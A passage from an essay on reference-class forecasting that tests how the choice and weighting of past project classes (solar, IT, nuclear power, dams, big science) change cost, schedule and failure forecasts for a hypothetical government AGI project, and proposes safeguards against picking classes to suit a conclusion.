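The geometric mean also becomes zero if any value is zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next most extreme value, so the result depends partly on that value. Some results in his table are impossible. For the share of resources that governments and companies control, the geometric mean (29.4%) is higher than the arithmetic mean (20%), which can't happen with the same data and weights. For AI's share of the economy, the arithmetic mean (30.5%) is lower than the smallest estimate (34.3%). He calls the work rough and doesn't present his priors as final. The species class has neither contradiction, but it is safer to use as an illustration of pooling than as evidence about AI.

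The rule matters for the invented project too. The failure figures from space projects, wartime weapons, big science and Davidson's formula imply chances of success of 89%, 50%, 33% and 1%. They don't measure quite the same event, but averaging them shows how much the rule matters:

| Pooling rule, equal weights | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 43% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 32% |
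| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 20% |

The geometric mean of the classes' chances of failure is 43%, so the geometric means for success and failure add up to only 63% instead of 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) avoids this, and can be a sensible way to combine several people's judgements of one event. For a forecaster who is unsure which class applies, however, the ordinary rules of probability give the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

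Putting all the past projects into one pile is also a pooling rule. If the forecaster combines the IT projects and nuclear power stations in the 2023 Oxford table, 19% of them overran by more than half, compared with 36.5% if the two classes get equal weight. IT gets 97% of the weight in the combined pile because the compilers found more IT projects.

### Which conclusions survive a change of weights

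The table below mixes five classes from the 2023 Oxford data in different proportions.

| Weights | On or under $500 billion | Above $750 billion | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solar | 61% | 0% | $505 billion |
| Half solar, half IT | 60% | 9% | $685 billion |
| Solar, IT, defence, aerospace and nuclear power equally | 36% | 27% | $803 billion |
| 80% IT, 20% nuclear power | 48% | 25% | $912 billion |
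| Half IT, half nuclear power | 31% | 37% | $983 billion |
| 20% IT, 80% nuclear power | 14% | 48% | $1.05 trillion |
| All nuclear power | 3% | 55% | $1.1 trillion |

In every class, at least 39% of projects went over budget, so $500 billion is not a P80 under any weighting of the classes. A government that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget has to set aside more than that, even if it believes that the whole project will have the same overrun risk as a solar farm.

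Other conclusions depend on the weights. Whether the estimate is more likely than not to hold changes between the second and third rows. In a mixture of IT and nuclear power, the mean exceeds $1 trillion only if nuclear power gets more than 57% of the weight. The means are less reliable than the percentages when IT has much weight because, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn, the distribution of IT overruns may have no finite mean.

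The weights on failure matter even more. At NASA's cancellation rate, the project would have a 71% chance of both succeeding and staying within its P80 cost (0.89 × 0.8). The wartime programmes give 40% and big science 27%. No increase in the cost uplift makes up for that difference, because money set aside for overruns doesn't show that the goal is achievable.

A longer schedule would also change the forecast. *Should we build more large dams?* found that each extra year of planned construction was associated with an increase of 5% to 6% in the cost overrun. For public-sector IT, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found an increase of 4.2 percentage points per extra year. If the government responded to a gloomy forecast by planning for eight years instead of four, the extra four years would add about 17 points, or $84 billion, at the IT rate. That assumes the relationship holds for a far larger project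 and that the extra time itself raises the cost. Larger projects also take longer, so size may explain part of the increase.

Freitas-Groff suggests that when each side in a dispute picks the class that suits it, even a long list of classes helps by showing which ones someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number. Anyone who says the AGI project will probably stay within $500 billion is relying mainly on solar farms and IT systems. The two sides can then argue about whether frontier AI research resembles either.

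### Signs of a class chosen to suit a conclusion

A supporter of the project could take the solar farms' mean cost, the Manhattan Project's schedule and the success of Apollo, and promise AGI for $505 billion in 4.2 years. An opponent could take the IT tail average, the nuclear P80 for the schedule and big science's failure rate, and predict a $2.8 trillion project that lasts 8.2 years and has a 67% chance of failure. Both would be quoting real records. The warning signs are a change of class from one forecast to the next for no reason related to the work, and a change of statistic with it.

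Another sign is a class that becomes narrower after someone has seen the results. The 40 North American dams in *Should we build more large dams?* overran by 11% on average, against 104% for the rest. An American official could argue that only North American dams are relevant and forecast $555 billion instead of $1.02 trillion. But the regional differences were not significant once the researchers controlled for scale and other factors, and they suspected that relying on the North American record had made planners elsewhere too optimistic. Narrowing can also raise the forecast. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 18% of public-sector IT projects overran by more than 25%, but among data management projects, which sound closer to AI, the share was 41%.

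Statistical adjustment can have the same effect while looking more objective. The dam researchers fitted models that adjust for a country's inflation, income and other features. For the planned Diamer-Bhasha dam in Pakistan, they predicted a cost overrun of 44% and a delay of 60%. For a similar dam in the United States, the predictions fell to 16% and 0.05%. Almost no delay is hard to believe when the North American dams in the same data were 27% late on average. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* allows forecasters to adjust an uplift for the project's own features only if they have hard evidence, because otherwise the adjustment reintroduces the optimism.

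### Fixing the choices in advance

Choosing a class "involves both art and science", as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) puts it, so no rule will remove the need for judgement. A government can still make people commit to their judgements before they know what forecasts they will produce.

The simplest safeguard is to name the classes before looking at their results. Britain did something similar for transport. Flyvbjerg recounts that in 2004 the Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted reference classes for whole categories of project, so the promoters of a new railway have to use the rail class even if they would prefer the road class. It is partly too late to do this for AGI, since anyone can look up the Oxford averages. The government could have one group choose classes and weights from a description of the work while another group collects the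 results. It could also commit to classes that nobody has yet compiled, such as a full list of large scientific instruments with their original goals.

The forecaster should also write down the reasons for excluding projects. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) excludes projects that started before 1993, because estimating practice had changed and the researchers wanted a class relevant to current planning. They had also found that forecasts had become more accurate, so the rule probably lowered the uplifts. Readers can judge whether the rule was fair because the study states it. The same rule would be harder to defend for dams, whose cost forecasts showed no improvement between 1934 and 2007.

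Publishing the weights lets other people redo the calculation. If officials change the weights from 50% each on IT and nuclear power to 80% on IT and 20% on nuclear power, the forecast chance of an overrun of 50% or more falls from 36.5% to 25.4%. Anyone can then ask what officials learned that led to the change. Officials should also publish any weight on "none of these", since it is the easiest to drop when a minister wants a single number.

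The third safeguard is to set the dates for revision at the start, so that nobody can wait for a good month or keep postponing the review after a bad one. Suitable dates would be the opening of the first large site, the end of the first full-scale training run and each annual budget. The forecaster can also publish in advance how the weights will move. Suppose they begin equal and the project's cost passes $750 billion. That happens to 55% of nuclear power stations but only 18% of IT projects, so the weight on nuclear power becomes:

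(0.5 × 55%) ÷ 36.5% ≈ 75%

At that point, the tail averages are the right figures to use. With 75% of the weight on nuclear power's 204% and 25% on IT's 453%, the expected overrun is about 265%, and the expected final cost is $1.8 trillion. If the government published that figure at the start, legislators would know, before anyone asked them for more money, what final cost to expect once the project passed $750 billion.
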